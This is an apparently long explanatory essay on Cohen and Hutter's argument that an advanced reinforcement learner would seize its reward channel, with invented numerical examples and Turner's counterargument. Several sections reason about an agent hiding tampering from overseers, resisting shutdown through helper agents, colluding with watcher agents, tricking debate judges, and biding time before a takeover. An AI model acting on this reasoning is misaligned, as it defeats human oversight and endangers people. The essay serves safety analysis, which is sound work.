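Much of this depends on which model is simpler, and that depends on what the agent already knows. For the chess program, one model might be thousands of bits longer than the other, which would make its prior too small for any plausible amount of evidence to overcome. A system first trained on a huge body of human writing already has the concepts of satisfaction, keyboards, sensors and scores, so it can state either model just by referring to them. If the proximal model were ten bits longer in such a system, its prior would be about 0.001, as in the paper's example.

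Real networks don't explicitly count bits, but a comment on the forum post *Seriously, what goes wrong with "reward the agent when it makes you smile"?* argues informally that training favors simplicity anyway. The fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) a mechanism needs, the more the others are free to vary. More of the possible networks therefore contain that mechanism, and training is more likely to find one of them. This is a reason to care about simplicity, but it doesn't establish which of the two models is simpler.

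There are reasons to favor either model. The distal model needs a rule for turning the woman's satisfaction into a number, so that it can predict 0.7 on one evening and 0.8 on another, and some account of her typing mistakes. The proximal model needs neither to explain why the reward matches the number she typed, although it has to model her just as closely to predict that number in advance. But human writing contains far more about what people want than about the registers that hold a score, so the familiar idea may be easier for a network to represent. Nobody appears to have measured the difference in a trained system, so any particular prior, including the one in the worked example, is a guess.

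In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner writes that he now thinks models are more likely to pursue reward directly than he did in 2022, partly because they already know the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so the training can strengthen a tendency to seek it. He also suggests that models learn from their training text the stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward, and may later act it out because they see themselves as smart AIs. These predictions concern what a model will want rather than what it believes its reward depends on. But they do make it harder to argue that a system trained on human text would never consider the proximal model, since that text includes discussions of the idea.

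## When an agent would test which explanation is right

An agent can take both models seriously and never find out which is right. While the reward channel works normally, both models predict the same rewards, and the same honest work is best under either one. To learn more, the agent has to wait for an accident or interfere with the channel, and interfering takes time and might get the agent switched off. Two of the six assumptions concern whether the agent would interfere as a test. Assumption 2 is that an advanced agent rationally weighs what it would gain and lose by learning, and Assumption 4 is that, according to both models, it would lose little by testing.

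### The value of information

The value of a piece of information is the expected reward of the agent's best plan if it could learn the information first, minus the expected reward of its best plan without it. Information that could not change the plan has no value. Cohen described an extreme case on the podcast Hear This Idea, in which the agent thinks one model is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. If each reward is at most 1, learning which model is right is worth at most about five billionths of a unit of reward, so the agent should not bother to find out.

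An invented example shows what happens between the extremes. Suppose that honest work in the town earns 0.6 a step and that the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 0.001. If that model is right, control of the channel would earn 1.0 a step. If the distal model is right, seizing the channel would earn almost nothing, because it would make the woman miserable. Without a test, the agent's best plan is honest work, which earns 0.6 × H over H steps. With a free test, it would take the channel if the proximal model turned out to be right and carry on working if not, for an expected total of

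0.001 × 1.0 × H + 0.999 × 0.6 × H = 0.6004 × H

The value of the information is the difference, 0.0004 × H. If the agent gives up 5 units of reward in lost work to run the test, the test is worthwhile once H exceeds 5 / 0.0004, or 12,500 steps. That is 34 years if each step is an evening, or about three and a half hours if each step is a second.

The example assumes that the agent could take the channel and keep it. If the agent instead expects an 80% chance of success and no reward after a failure, the gain from switching falls from 0.4 to 0.2 per step, and the test is worthwhile only over more than 25,000 steps. An agent that expected less than a 60% chance of success would stay with honest work whatever the test showed, so it would have no reason to run the test. This fits Cohen's view that moderately capable agents would do better by behaving well.

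### What "cheap" has to mean

So far the only downside of testing has been a fixed loss of 5 units of reward. But people might also notice the test and shut the agent down for good, so that it gets no reward afterwards. If the probability of this is d, the agent's expected reward is (1 − d) × 0.6004 × H − 5 if it tests and 0.6 × H if it never does. Over a long horizon the 5 units hardly matter, and testing gives more reward only if d is below 0.0004 / 0.6004, which is about 0.0007, or 1 in 1,500.

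A longer horizon makes the fixed loss of reward from testing less important, but not the risk of shutdown, because the agent has more reward to lose as well as more to gain. Over a million steps, the answer is worth 400 units and the fixed loss is still 5, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of shutdown lowers expected reward by about 600. This agent would therefore expect to lose reward by running a test that takes a few minutes and goes unnoticed 999 times out of 1,000. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter use more careful wording than Assumption 4, writing that a rational agent should test both possibilities if it can do so "without risking much reward." How much is too much depends on how likely the agent thinks the proximal model is and how much reward it can get from honest work.

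| Probability of the proximal model | Highest acceptable risk if honest work earns 0.6 | Highest acceptable risk if honest work earns 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 19 |

Overseers who reward honest work generously give the agent less reason to experiment. But watching the agent closely deters it only while it thinks the proximal model is unlikely. An agent that thought the two models equally likely would accept a one in four chance of permanent shutdown to test them, and nobody knows what probability a trained system would initially give the proximal model.

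Whether a test is worthwhile for the agent also depends on how people would respond if they caught it. If they only repaired the channel and restarted the agent, it would lose a thousand steps of work, worth about 600 units. The agent in the first row could then accept even a one in ten chance of being caught, as long as it still had a million steps left.

### Whether a capable agent would weigh the costs this way

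Cohen makes Assumption 2 mainly because he thinks it is hard to act extremely competently without choosing sensibly which facts to find out. He told Hear This Idea that developers could design this ability in or find it by searching through possible policies, and he expects ordinary progress to produce it unless someone makes a special effort to avoid it. He lists the claim as an assumption partly because he has designed an exception, a pessimistic agent.

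An agent that plans rationally may still not experiment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a set of starting beliefs for AIXI that they call the dogmatic prior. The prior can be built around any behavior that a computer could carry out. In one version, it puts ten elevenths of its weight on a world that looks ordinary as long as AIXI sticks to that behavior but gives zero reward forever once AIXI departs from it. AIXI therefore expects at most an eleventh of the maximum reward from departing. If it expects more than a tenth of the maximum from sticking to the behavior, it never departs. It also never discovers that this world isn't the real one, because the two look the same until it departs.

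Leike and Hutter built this prior to show how badly AIXI can go wrong, and an agent would be unlikely to have it by chance. But a belief that tampering leads to permanent shutdown has the same structure, and overseers have good reason to encourage it. An agent that held this belief firmly enough would never test the channel, even if nobody was watching. A capable agent would have other evidence, though, such as how many technicians the council employs and how long they took to notice past faults. The punishing world in the proof would never provide such evidence.

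Designers can make an agent explore more than its own estimate of the risks would justify. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as one way to ease AIXI's problem. An agent using it picks one of its models at random, giving each model a chance equal to the probability it assigns that model, and acts for a while as if the model were true. The agent in the town would act on the proximal model for about one stretch in a thousand, without weighing the risk of shutdown.

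An agent curious enough to test the reward channel regardless of risk may not last long. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any computable environment. The guarantee requires an agent to keep trying everything, including things it cannot undo. They proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction, which they count as incapacitation. The proof assumes that no sequence of actions leads to nearly maximal reward forever, but the 2022 argument supposes that securing the reward channel would do so, so the general theorem does not carry over directly. However, Cohen, Catt and Hutter note that the result holds for every existing agent of this type even without the assumption. An agent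 this curious would probably try many other fatal things too, so the agents that survive to become dangerous are more likely to be those that weigh the risk.

An agent may also have reasons to prefer one answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes agents that can influence what they learn about their own goal. In its example, an agent on a small grid can ask its mother or its father whether to be a banker or a doctor, and then go to a pile of money or a stethoscope. The banker's goal is worth 10 and the doctor's is worth 1, so an agent that can choose which parent to ask has a reason to ask whichever one will say "banker." The experiments illustrate agents learning the wrong thing, asking when they already know the answer, and refusing to learn. In the 2022 argument, by contrast, the agent's beliefs about where reward comes from do not change the reward it receives,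 and it does best with accurate ones. If developers built an agent that could influence what it learned about its goal, it would probably be biased toward the proximal model, since a number is easier to control than a person's satisfaction.

### Whether a cheap test exists

Cohen defends Assumption 4 by arguing that a test requires only as much sacrifice as the least demanding way to run it. Anyone who denies the assumption must therefore claim that a very capable agent, however widely it searched, could find no way to run the test with little sacrifice. He thinks they have the burden of proof in each particular setting, and he doubts that human operators could anticipate and block every experiment that required little sacrifice.

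His case is stronger because the size of the interference hardly matters. Suppose the woman types 0.70 and the agent has arranged for the program to store 0.71. If faults of this kind are rare, receiving 0.71 is as strong evidence against the distal model as receiving 1.00 would be, and people are much less likely to notice it. The agent may not need to interfere at all, since the woman's own typing mistakes provide the same kind of evidence, and overseers can't prevent every mistake even if they punish tests.

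The defense is weaker on what the agent knows beforehand. Even if a low-risk test exists, the agent might not be able to tell it from a high-risk one, and it decides based on its own estimate of the risk. Overseers could exploit this by planting false opportunities, such as a program that looks unguarded but raises an alarm. If one in a hundred apparent opportunities were a trap that led to permanent shutdown, the agent in the example would test only if it gave the proximal model a probability above about 1.5%. Such traps could deter an agent that began with a probability of 0.1%, as long as no accident had already raised that probability.

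### Agents that stop learning

A test is useless to an agent that will never see its result. Suppose developers train an agent on reward, then stop sending it any, and the agent knows this. It still tries to maximize the reward it would have received, but the two models no longer differ in any prediction it could check. Cohen has acknowledged that the 2022 argument therefore depends on a test being possible, a premise the paper did not list separately. He keeps the number of assumptions at six by counting the cost of an impossible test as infinite, so Assumption 4 fails for such an agent.

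He doubts that this will protect people, because he expects learning on the job to be extremely useful, and in some settings essential, and he thinks few developers will give it up without a good reason. Stopping the updates to a network's parameters may not be enough either. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he expects advanced networks to do something like hypothesis testing within their own computation, so a network with fixed parameters might still be able to test if it could see its reward. The protection also depends on the agent not having learned the answer already. If a single glitch during training moved it to odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the proximal model, it would still hold those odds after training ended.

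Another design, which Cohen credits to Tom Everitt, keeps learning but gains nothing from tampering. The agent estimates what rewards it would have seen if it had followed a fixed policy known to be safe, and it learns about its goal only from those rewards. The safe policy never interferes with the channel, so nothing the agent does to the channel can shift its confidence from one model to the other.

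### Hedging between the two models

Agents like these remain uncertain about which model is right. According to Cohen, they should maximize the average of the two models' predictions, weighted by the models' probabilities. In the magic box case, a capable enough agent would put a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It would devote vast resources both to protecting the paper and to improving the world, because its reward might depend on the number on the box. Since reward is at most 1 under either model, neither goal can outweigh the other merely by offering larger numbers.

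How much this protects people depends on the probabilities the agent assigns to the models. In the town example, an agent that gave the proximal model a probability of 0.001 would secure the channel only if doing so lowered the woman's satisfaction by less than about 0.0004. An agent that thought the models equally likely would secure it even if her satisfaction fell from 0.6 to just above 0.2.

However, even a little doubt could keep the agent from causing human extinction. Cohen told Hear This Idea that an agent would pick the actions that reduced its chance of losing maximal reward from one in a million to one in ten million. Suppose this required the energy people live on, and their deaths would reduce the distal model's reward from 0.6 to 0. By taking the energy, an agent 99.9% sure of the proximal model would gain less than a millionth of a unit of reward per step on average and lose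 0.0006, so it would leave people the energy. A second, independent test could raise its odds on the proximal model to a billion to one, and the expected loss would then be smaller than the gain. So the argument for human extinction relies on the agent becoming almost certain, and testing is the most direct way for it to become so certain.

An agent that stayed uncertain about which explanation is right would still not be safe in every sense, because it would have a reason to control the reward channel. Its uncertainty would also protect only what the distal model covers. That is the whole world in the magic box example, but only one woman's satisfaction in the town example, where other people would matter to the agent only as far as they mattered to her.

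*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent designed to be uncertain about its goal. The agent treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted in the situations they had in mind, and it plans cautiously in other situations. It samples several goals that fit the evidence and chooses the plan whose lowest score across them is highest. If the agent in the town applied this rule to the two models, honest work would score 0.6 and any plan that secured the channel at the woman's expense would score less, however probable the proximal model was. Cohen considers the approach potentially promising but has struggled to work out, even in theory, how to specify which goals the designers could have been trying to convey. If the list left out what they really wanted, a plan could turn out worse for them than its lowest score.

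## From controlling the signal to taking control from people

Suppose the agent in the town has run its test, or learned enough from accidents, and is almost certain that its reward is whatever number is in the memory cell. It also knows how to overwrite the cell. According to the 2022 argument, the agent would do so and also take control from everyone who could undo the change.

### Why changing the number is not enough

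In an invented example, the agent plans over 10,000 evenings, about 27 years, and honest work earns it 0.6 an evening, or 6,000 in total. If it only sets the cell to 1, the bus timetables stop arriving and a technician comes to look. If there is a one in ten chance each evening that someone finds the change and switches the agent off for good, it can expect about ten evenings of full reward. The hack is easy, but it earns 10 units instead of 6,000. That is why Cohen told Hear This Idea that the hack alone would be a poor plan.

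A cleverer agent would change the number and keep working. The buses run on time and the woman types her scores as before, but the scores no longer reach the agent. If this cuts the chance of discovery to one in 100,000 an evening, the agent can expect about 9,500 units, which is more than it would get from honest work or from any takeover with less than a 95% chance of success. Cohen said on the podcast that events without recognizable effects matter little strategically, which is fair in the short run, since the town still gets its buses. But the woman can no longer correct the agent through its reward, and the agent still has a reason to look for something safer, because it expects to lose about 500 units to the risk of discovery.

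In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen argues that an off-switch may not be enough. Cohen grants that designers could build an agent that plans as if nobody will press a particular button, and that such an agent would not guard the button. But it could still foresee that someone might unplug it or bomb it, and a plan that failed without its continued attention would be weak. Cohen therefore expects it to set up something that carries on without it, such as a helper agent that protects the reward channel. Pressing the button would then stop the original agent but leave the helper running.

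### The easiest hack

The best-known objection to this argument comes from a tongue-in-cheek tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, reproduced in the blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*. He wrote that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function." According to the forum post *The Lebowski Theorem*, an AI clever enough to kill everyone could more easily bribe a person to change its source code, copy itself with a reward function that is easier to satisfy, or fire gamma rays at its own memory until its reward counter reaches the maximum.

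The objection is right that these hacks are easier, but an agent of the kind Cohen describes ranks plans by expected reward, so ease matters only if it affects the reward. The bribed person might confess, and the technicians might replace the damaged memory, so the agent would still need to keep the hack from being undone. The University of Oxford article compares the agent to a heroin addict, except that its habit would not impair its thinking. It would still be able to plan as well as before, and it would plan to protect its reward.

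Bach's joke better fits an agent that learns only by habit, repeating whatever has led to reward in the past. Once the cell was stuck at 1, such an agent would get a reward of 1 whatever it did, so it would have no reason to guard the cell rather than sit idle. The 2022 argument applies only to an agent that looks ahead and foresees the technician coming. A reader's comment on *The Lebowski Theorem* mentions the idea that nobody has heard from other civilizations because they, or their AIs, all ended up hacking their own rewards. If Cohen is right, such AIs should be easier to notice than this explanation implies, since they would be gathering energy to protect themselves.

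Cohen's interviewers also suggested that the agent could make a takeover unnecessary by tampering with itself. For example, it could erase its memories of the evenings when it got less than the maximum reward, so that its average looked perfect. Cohen replied that this wouldn't bring reward under any model of the world that fits the agent's records. The agent chooses among futures by the reward they will bring, and forgetting a bad evening doesn't increase the reward on later ones.

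Rewriting the objective fails for a similar reason. Suppose the agent considers rewriting itself to be satisfied with any number. Under its current objective, this plan has a low expected reward, because the rewritten agent would not protect the memory cell and somebody would probably reset it. The plan looks good only to an agent that scores each future by whatever its rewritten self would report. Someone could build such an agent by mistake. It would be useless, but it might well do nothing more after rewriting itself and harm nobody.

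### Why the agent would keep adding defenses

The interviewers suggested that the agent would weigh the resources each defense would use against its benefit. Cohen replied that people have an intuitive sense that using energy is bad, and that it is unclear how to build this into an agent that picks actions only to maximize reward. He therefore expects the agent to cut even a one-in-a-million risk, spread over the next million years, to one in ten million.

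Even a small reduction in risk can add a lot to the agent's expected reward. For example, an agent might plan over a billion steps and receive a reward of 1 at every step if nothing ever disturbs the channel, and no reward at all otherwise. A one in a million risk of disturbance then lowers its expected reward by 1,000, and a one in ten million risk lowers it by 100. A defense that reduces the risk from the first level to the second, perhaps a system for deflecting comets, therefore raises expected reward by 900. The agent's objective doesn't count the energy the defense uses, so nothing offsets this gain.

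Each further tenfold cut in the risk is worth a tenth as much as the last: 90 units, then 9, then 0.9. A person would eventually lose interest because she has other uses for her time, but the agent has none, since energy left for growing food adds nothing to the number in the cell. Designers could try to subtract a penalty for energy use from its reward, but if the penalty arrives through the reward channel, an agent that controls the channel also controls the penalty.

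The agent might still stop expanding its defenses once it is nearly certain of its reward. Cohen told Hear This Idea that an agent already sure of maximal reward to within one part in ten billion would be wary of doing anything unprecedented, such as breaking apart its own computer, because something might go wrong. He was explaining why the agent would not tinker with itself, but the same caution applies to building a planet-scale defense system. With a billion steps ahead, an agent that confident has only a tenth of a unit of reward left to gain, so a new project with more than a one in ten billion chance of backfiring would not be worth starting.

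What happens to people depends on whether they lose their food and power before the agent reaches that point. They would probably lose their power early, because people who know about the agent and have tools are a much bigger risk to it than comets. In the University of Oxford article, the agent has glued a photograph of a smiling person over its camera and might eliminate anyone who could remove it. But disarming those people would achieve nearly as much as killing them. The conclusion that everyone dies depends more on the competition for energy, which requires the agent to keep building after it has already won.

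### When a takeover pays

A commenter on Cohen's essay could see how the six assumptions led to an agent that intervenes in its reward, but not how catastrophe followed without further assumptions. Cohen's direct reply addressed the commenter's other objections but not this one. The abstract of Cohen and colleagues' paper in *AI Magazine* also goes only as far as the intervention. The commenter had a point, because the agent must at least expect more reward from taking over than from behaving, and none of the six assumptions guarantees this.

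The comparison is simple if we leave out the details. Suppose that compliance (doing as people want and leaving them in control) earns the agent an average of r per step over its planning horizon. A takeover succeeds with probability q and then earns 1 per step, and if it fails people shut the agent down and it earns 0. The expected average from a takeover is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

so a takeover pays only when q is greater than r. An agent that earns 0.95 for honest work needs more than a 95% chance of success. People who are generous with reward can therefore deter an agent that is capable but not overwhelmingly so.

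But r is an average over the whole period the agent plans for, including the time after people expect to have switched it off. The table, again with invented numbers, shows how much this matters for an agent planning over 10,000 evenings.

| What the agent expects if it complies | Average reward, r | Chance of success that a takeover needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 every evening | 0.6 | above 60% |
| 0.95 every evening | 0.95 | above 95% |
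| 0.95 every evening, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanent shutdown each evening | about 0.6 | above about 60% |
| 0.95 every evening until a newer model replaces it after 1,000 evenings | 0.095 | above 9.5% |

A small but steady risk of shutdown cancels the whole benefit of the higher reward. The last row is the most worrying because developers routinely replace their systems with newer ones. An agent in that position has little to lose, so it might attempt a takeover that would probably fail.

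In theory, overseers could protect themselves just by changing the scale. If the woman typed scores between 0.99 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1, the agent would still prefer good evenings to bad ones, and its r would never fall below 0.99 while it was running. In practice, the agent would have to learn from differences of a thousandth, which noise could easily hide. The change also does nothing about replacement, and it fails against an agent that is 99.9% sure of winning.

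As with the test, a milder response to failure makes the attempt more attractive, at least to an agent that cares only about its reward. If the agent still earned 0.5 after a failed takeover, it would need only an 80% chance of success to justify an attempt when r is 0.9.

The agent can also wait. Suppose r is 0.6, a takeover tonight would succeed with probability 0.7, and in 1,000 evenings the agent expects to have a plan that succeeds with probability 0.95. Acting tonight is worth 7,000 units. Working honestly for 1,000 evenings and then acting is worth 600 + 0.95 × 9,000, or 9,150. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a long paper on the dangers of AI agents, also describes an agent that holds off from tampering until it has a workable plan for taking over. To the town, those 1,000 evenings would look like a good record. (A shorter horizon changes the comparison, because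 preparations take up more of the time the agent cares about.)

Some philosophers doubt the more general claim that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to protect itself and gain power. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, discusses Gallow's argument that if an agent's desires were picked at random, we should not give "better than even odds" to its making choices that promote its own survival. This has less force against the 2022 argument, which concerns one particular desire. An agent that wants a high number to keep arriving has a reason to prevent shutdown, whatever randomly chosen agents would do. But Gallow also questions how strong these tendencies are, and Clark concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without its size. In the town, the size depends on q and r, and nobody has measured either for a real system.

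### Whether a takeover can succeed

Assumptions 5 and 6 are about q. Assumption 5 concerns whether a takeover is possible, and Cohen puts the burden of proof on anyone who says it isn't, as he does with tests that take little effort. Under Assumption 6, he expects a very capable agent to find a way to take over if one exists.

He also mentions a 2002 experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to persuade volunteers, who played its operators, to give him wider access to the world. All three had believed that nothing he said could persuade them, but two gave in. The experiment is weak evidence about a takeover, since it had only three volunteers and the world was not really at stake. But it suggests that an operator's confidence that she can resist persuasion is a poor predictor of whether she will.

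The weak point of Assumption 5 is the word "possible." The agent in the town needs a scheme that works with probability greater than r, and the absence of an impossibility proof is very weak evidence that one exists. For example, no theoretical argument rules out guessing a stranger's forty-character password on the first attempt, and anyone with a keyboard has the actions to do it, but the chance of success is tiny. One of Cohen's interviewers pointed out that large, well-organized groups have tried to conquer the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it is very hard. He also accepts that there may be theoretical arguments against takeover in special settings, such as a sealed room.

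Assumption 6 is that the more capable player will probably win if winning is possible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the standard comparison with chess programs, whose moves we cannot predict even though we know they will beat us. Cohen treats the assumption as little more than a definition. He defines a dangerously advanced AI as one that could take over the world if it wanted to, and he says that Assumption 6 amounts to the claim that this idea is coherent. He makes no such claim about an agent only as clever as Einstein.

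Stated this way, Assumption 6 is hard to deny, but much of the uncertainty shifts to whether anyone will build an agent that far ahead. The assumption also doesn't specify what each side starts with. A chess grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks can lose to a decent amateur, and people start with the power stations and the weapons. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a rogue AI would have to rely on human infrastructure for energy and hardware until robots are as dexterous as people. An agent that removed people before then would lose the electricity that keeps its memory cell running. It would do better to influence them, and in a dictatorship it might only need to influence the leader, according to the paper.

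Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, goes further and offers a proof that superhuman AI cannot exist under certain conditions. The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to stop and collect the larger share of a pot or to pass and let the pot grow. Ismail assumes that the human player can see the AI's strategy by reading its program, responds in the best possible way, and has a mind that the AI cannot copy or predict. An AI that stops at the start does worse than ordinary people, who usually pass for a while. If it passes, the human knows how it will play and can end up with more than the AI.

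This does not refute Assumption 6. By Ismail's definition, an AI that loses to the human at even one game is not superhuman. The proof therefore needs only one such game, and a struggle for control of the power grid is a different game. Ismail also acknowledges that superhuman AI may be possible if people cannot read its strategy. The result is more useful as a reminder that a weaker player who knows the stronger player's plan can win. If technicians could read the agent's plans before it carried them out, q would fall sharply, however clever the plans were.

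Limiting the agent's abilities would also lower q. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent pursuing almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes will bring about a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random or simple behavior is safe. For example, a robot taking random actions falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing a random objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective. Their theorem concerns objectives that describe people's wishes imperfectly, so it covers specification gaming more directly than a takeover of the reward channel. But one of their central quantities, the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome, is close to q. They also show that limiting capability by the right amount both averts catastrophe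 and produces valuable results, though their model does not show how to find that amount for a real system.

### Agents that check one another

On the podcast, Cohen says he doesn't think the town could solve this by installing several agents to watch each other, because the watchers would be the same kind of agent. A watcher no smarter than people would make little difference. A much smarter one would seize its own reward channel if it could, and a still more advanced agent could give it the chance. In Cohen's example, the advanced agent proposes to run a program that will take over the world and give all the agents maximal reward forever, as long as the others keep quiet. He sees no reason for them to refuse. He raises the same objection to recursive reward modeling, in which people oversee a slightly more capable agent, which helps them oversee a more capable one, and so on.

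Cohen expects two equally strong agents to cooperate, because most of what they need, such as a defense against comets, protects both. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also says that AIs could collude without being programmed to, particularly if they are copies of one system, which share the same goals. A loyal AI might not be able to protect people from a rogue one, either. The paper gives the example of an engineered virus, against which even a quickly designed vaccine would need months or years of trials and manufacturing.

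The weakest part of Cohen's case is the advanced agent's offer to the watcher. The agent has just decided to remove anything that could interfere with its reward, which includes the watcher, so the watcher has reason to doubt its promise. Suppose the watcher earns 0.9 an evening for honest checking, thinks the plot has a 95% chance of success, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the other agent will keep its promise. Joining is then worth 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, so the watcher does better to report the plot. The town could make reporting more likely by increasing the reward for it, but agents might then invent plots or stage them together. Cohen might answer that the promise could be written as code for the watcher to inspect, but a less capable agent might not be able to tell what a more capable agent's code will do.

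Another option is to set the agents against each other. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge reward the winner. Cohen objects that each debater has an incentive to trick the judge into running a program that takes over and settles the debate in its favor. The other debater would try to expose the trick, but once the judge stopped trusting a debater, its warnings would have no effect. Cohen compares relying on the opposing debater to expecting neither basketball team to score because the other team is on the court.

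He adds that the method would have to work every time. If each debate independently has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe falls below 20% by the eighth debate. The 80% figure is only an illustration, and the objection would be much weaker if the true figure were 99.9999% or if the debaters were too weak to attempt a takeover.

### Bargaining with the overseers

An agent that regards people as a risk could protect itself without removing them. Clark treats the human power to override an agent as a burden that the agent will try to reduce, and lists removal, compliance, indispensability and influence as ways to deal with it. The agent's choice depends on the resources each would take. The agent in the town might make itself so useful that the council would be unwilling to switch it off. That would take far fewer resources than a war, and people would survive,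 but they would still have lost control.

Clark also argues that caring about people's welfare would not rule this out. If an agent's goal is the total welfare of a town of 10,000 people, and ten of them can switch it off, then manipulating those ten harms only a thousandth of the population. So even an agent that was sure of the distal model, and therefore tried to satisfy people, might have a reason to take the decision away from them.

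People could also offer the agent a deal: a reward of 0.99 every evening, for as long as it wants, if it leaves the channel alone. The agent should accept if it thinks people will keep their word and its own chance of winning is below 99%. But the offer is hard to trust, because a council can't bind its successors for 10,000 evenings, and the more capable the agent becomes, the better the guarantee it will require. To satisfy an agent that cares about risks as small as one in a million, the guarantee would have to make it impossible for anyone to change the channel, which would give the agent most of what it could have gained by force.

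Offering the agent resources somewhere else would not help much. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers AIs that could build their own industry in space, where they would have less reason to compete with people for materials. But an agent trying to control its reward channel would still have a motive for conflict, since people on Earth could change its reward. The paper points out that this problem matters more in space, because distant machines need more autonomy and looser supervision.

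## Does reinforcement learning produce agents that aim at reward?

So far the agent in the town has chosen whatever it expects to bring the most reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (July 2022) that the usual kind of training is unlikely to produce such an agent, because reward shapes how an agent behaves without becoming what it wants. If he is right, the agent could train for years on the woman's scores and end up with no particular interest in them, and it would have no reason to secure the channel for their sake.

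### What reward does during training

Turner's essay is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network directly. The network takes in an observation and gives each available action a probability. The agent acts, reward arrives, and the training program changes the network's parameters, written θ, by a rule whose basic form is

θ ← θ + α · Gₜ · ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | oₜ)

- πθ(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, aₜ, after the observation oₜ.
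- ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | oₜ) is the direction in which to move the parameters so that this action becomes more likely.
- Gₜ is the discounted total of later rewards, as before.
- α is the learning rate, a number that the developers choose.

So the program makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that came after it.

To take made-up numbers, suppose the buses are late and the network can either revise the timetable or write an apology, each with probability 0.5. One parameter sets the odds between them and starts at 0. The agent revises the timetable and the woman types 0.8. With α set to 1, the parameter moves by 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, and the probability of revising rises to about 0.60. Had she typed 0.2, it would have risen to about 0.52. (Many versions subtract an average score first, so that a poor result makes the action less likely.)

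The score of 0.8 only sets the size of one adjustment. The network doesn't need to receive the score as an input, and it could become good at timetables without representing that scores exist. In AIXI's formula, by contrast, reward is part of the calculation that picks each action.

### Turner's case

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. In the town, such an agent would prefer a leaking reservoir with a 1 in its memory cell to a sound reservoir with a 0. It would count as a reward optimizer even if it never thought explicitly about reward, because the definition depends on its choices.

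Turner's main example is a robot that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot is processing trash and cans at those moments, so the training strengthens its tendency to notice trash and pick it up. Even if the robot later learns that the button drives its training, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because its training has never strengthened plans aimed at the button. He thinks it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because training itself to care about button presses would make it stop collecting trash, which it cares about now. Turner thinks this is why most people don't try to stimulate their own reward circuits, much as Hibbard thought foresight explains why most people refuse drugs.

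One objection is that the robot could notice early on that putting trash away leads to reward, and that this thought would then be strengthened. Turner replies that in a blue room the robot could equally notice that putting trash away leads to a blue wall, and nobody expects it to pursue blue walls. The comparison seems unfair, because the wall is blue whatever the robot does, while predicting when the reward button will be pressed can help the robot choose better actions.

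Turner's reply to the argument from selection is stronger. That argument holds that training should produce agents that want reward, because it keeps whatever gets high reward. Turner replies that evolution kept whatever passed on genes, yet it produced people who mostly want other things. Also, if the robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. These possibilities are tied in the same way as the box and the camera. Cohen expects a capable agent to notice the tie and test the possibilities, while Turner argues that training does not favor reward over the others.

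Textbooks contain proofs that certain algorithms eventually learn the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that if the conditions of those proofs held for people, anyone would travel across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. One condition is that the agent tries everything, and an agent that did so would soon die, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter found for their curious agents.

Turner exempts AIXI from his argument. He agrees that it would kill people and then give itself reward forever, but he doubts that real training leads to anything like it. He later made a similar exception for systems that get most of their power from explicit search, where a program compares possible futures by the reward each one brings.

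Turner has also revised the essay. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which is not generally true of policy-gradient methods. Their updates change whatever would make the rewarded action more likely, whether or not it caused the action. A note from September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network without using a learned model of the world. Turner has since maintained that its lesson applies more widely.

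### How strongly the score pulls

Several researchers objected in the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, argued that once a system understands the world well, it will get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training would then move it towards choosing what it expects to be rewarded, unless reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden added that a system trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out which action its rater will like most.

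Suppose that on 95 evenings in 100 the best work also gets the best score, 0.8. On the other five there is bad news, and an honest report scores 0.6 while one that omits the bad news scores 0.9. An agent that aims to serve the town averages 0.79 an evening and one that aims for the score averages 0.805, a small gap that persists as long as training continues.

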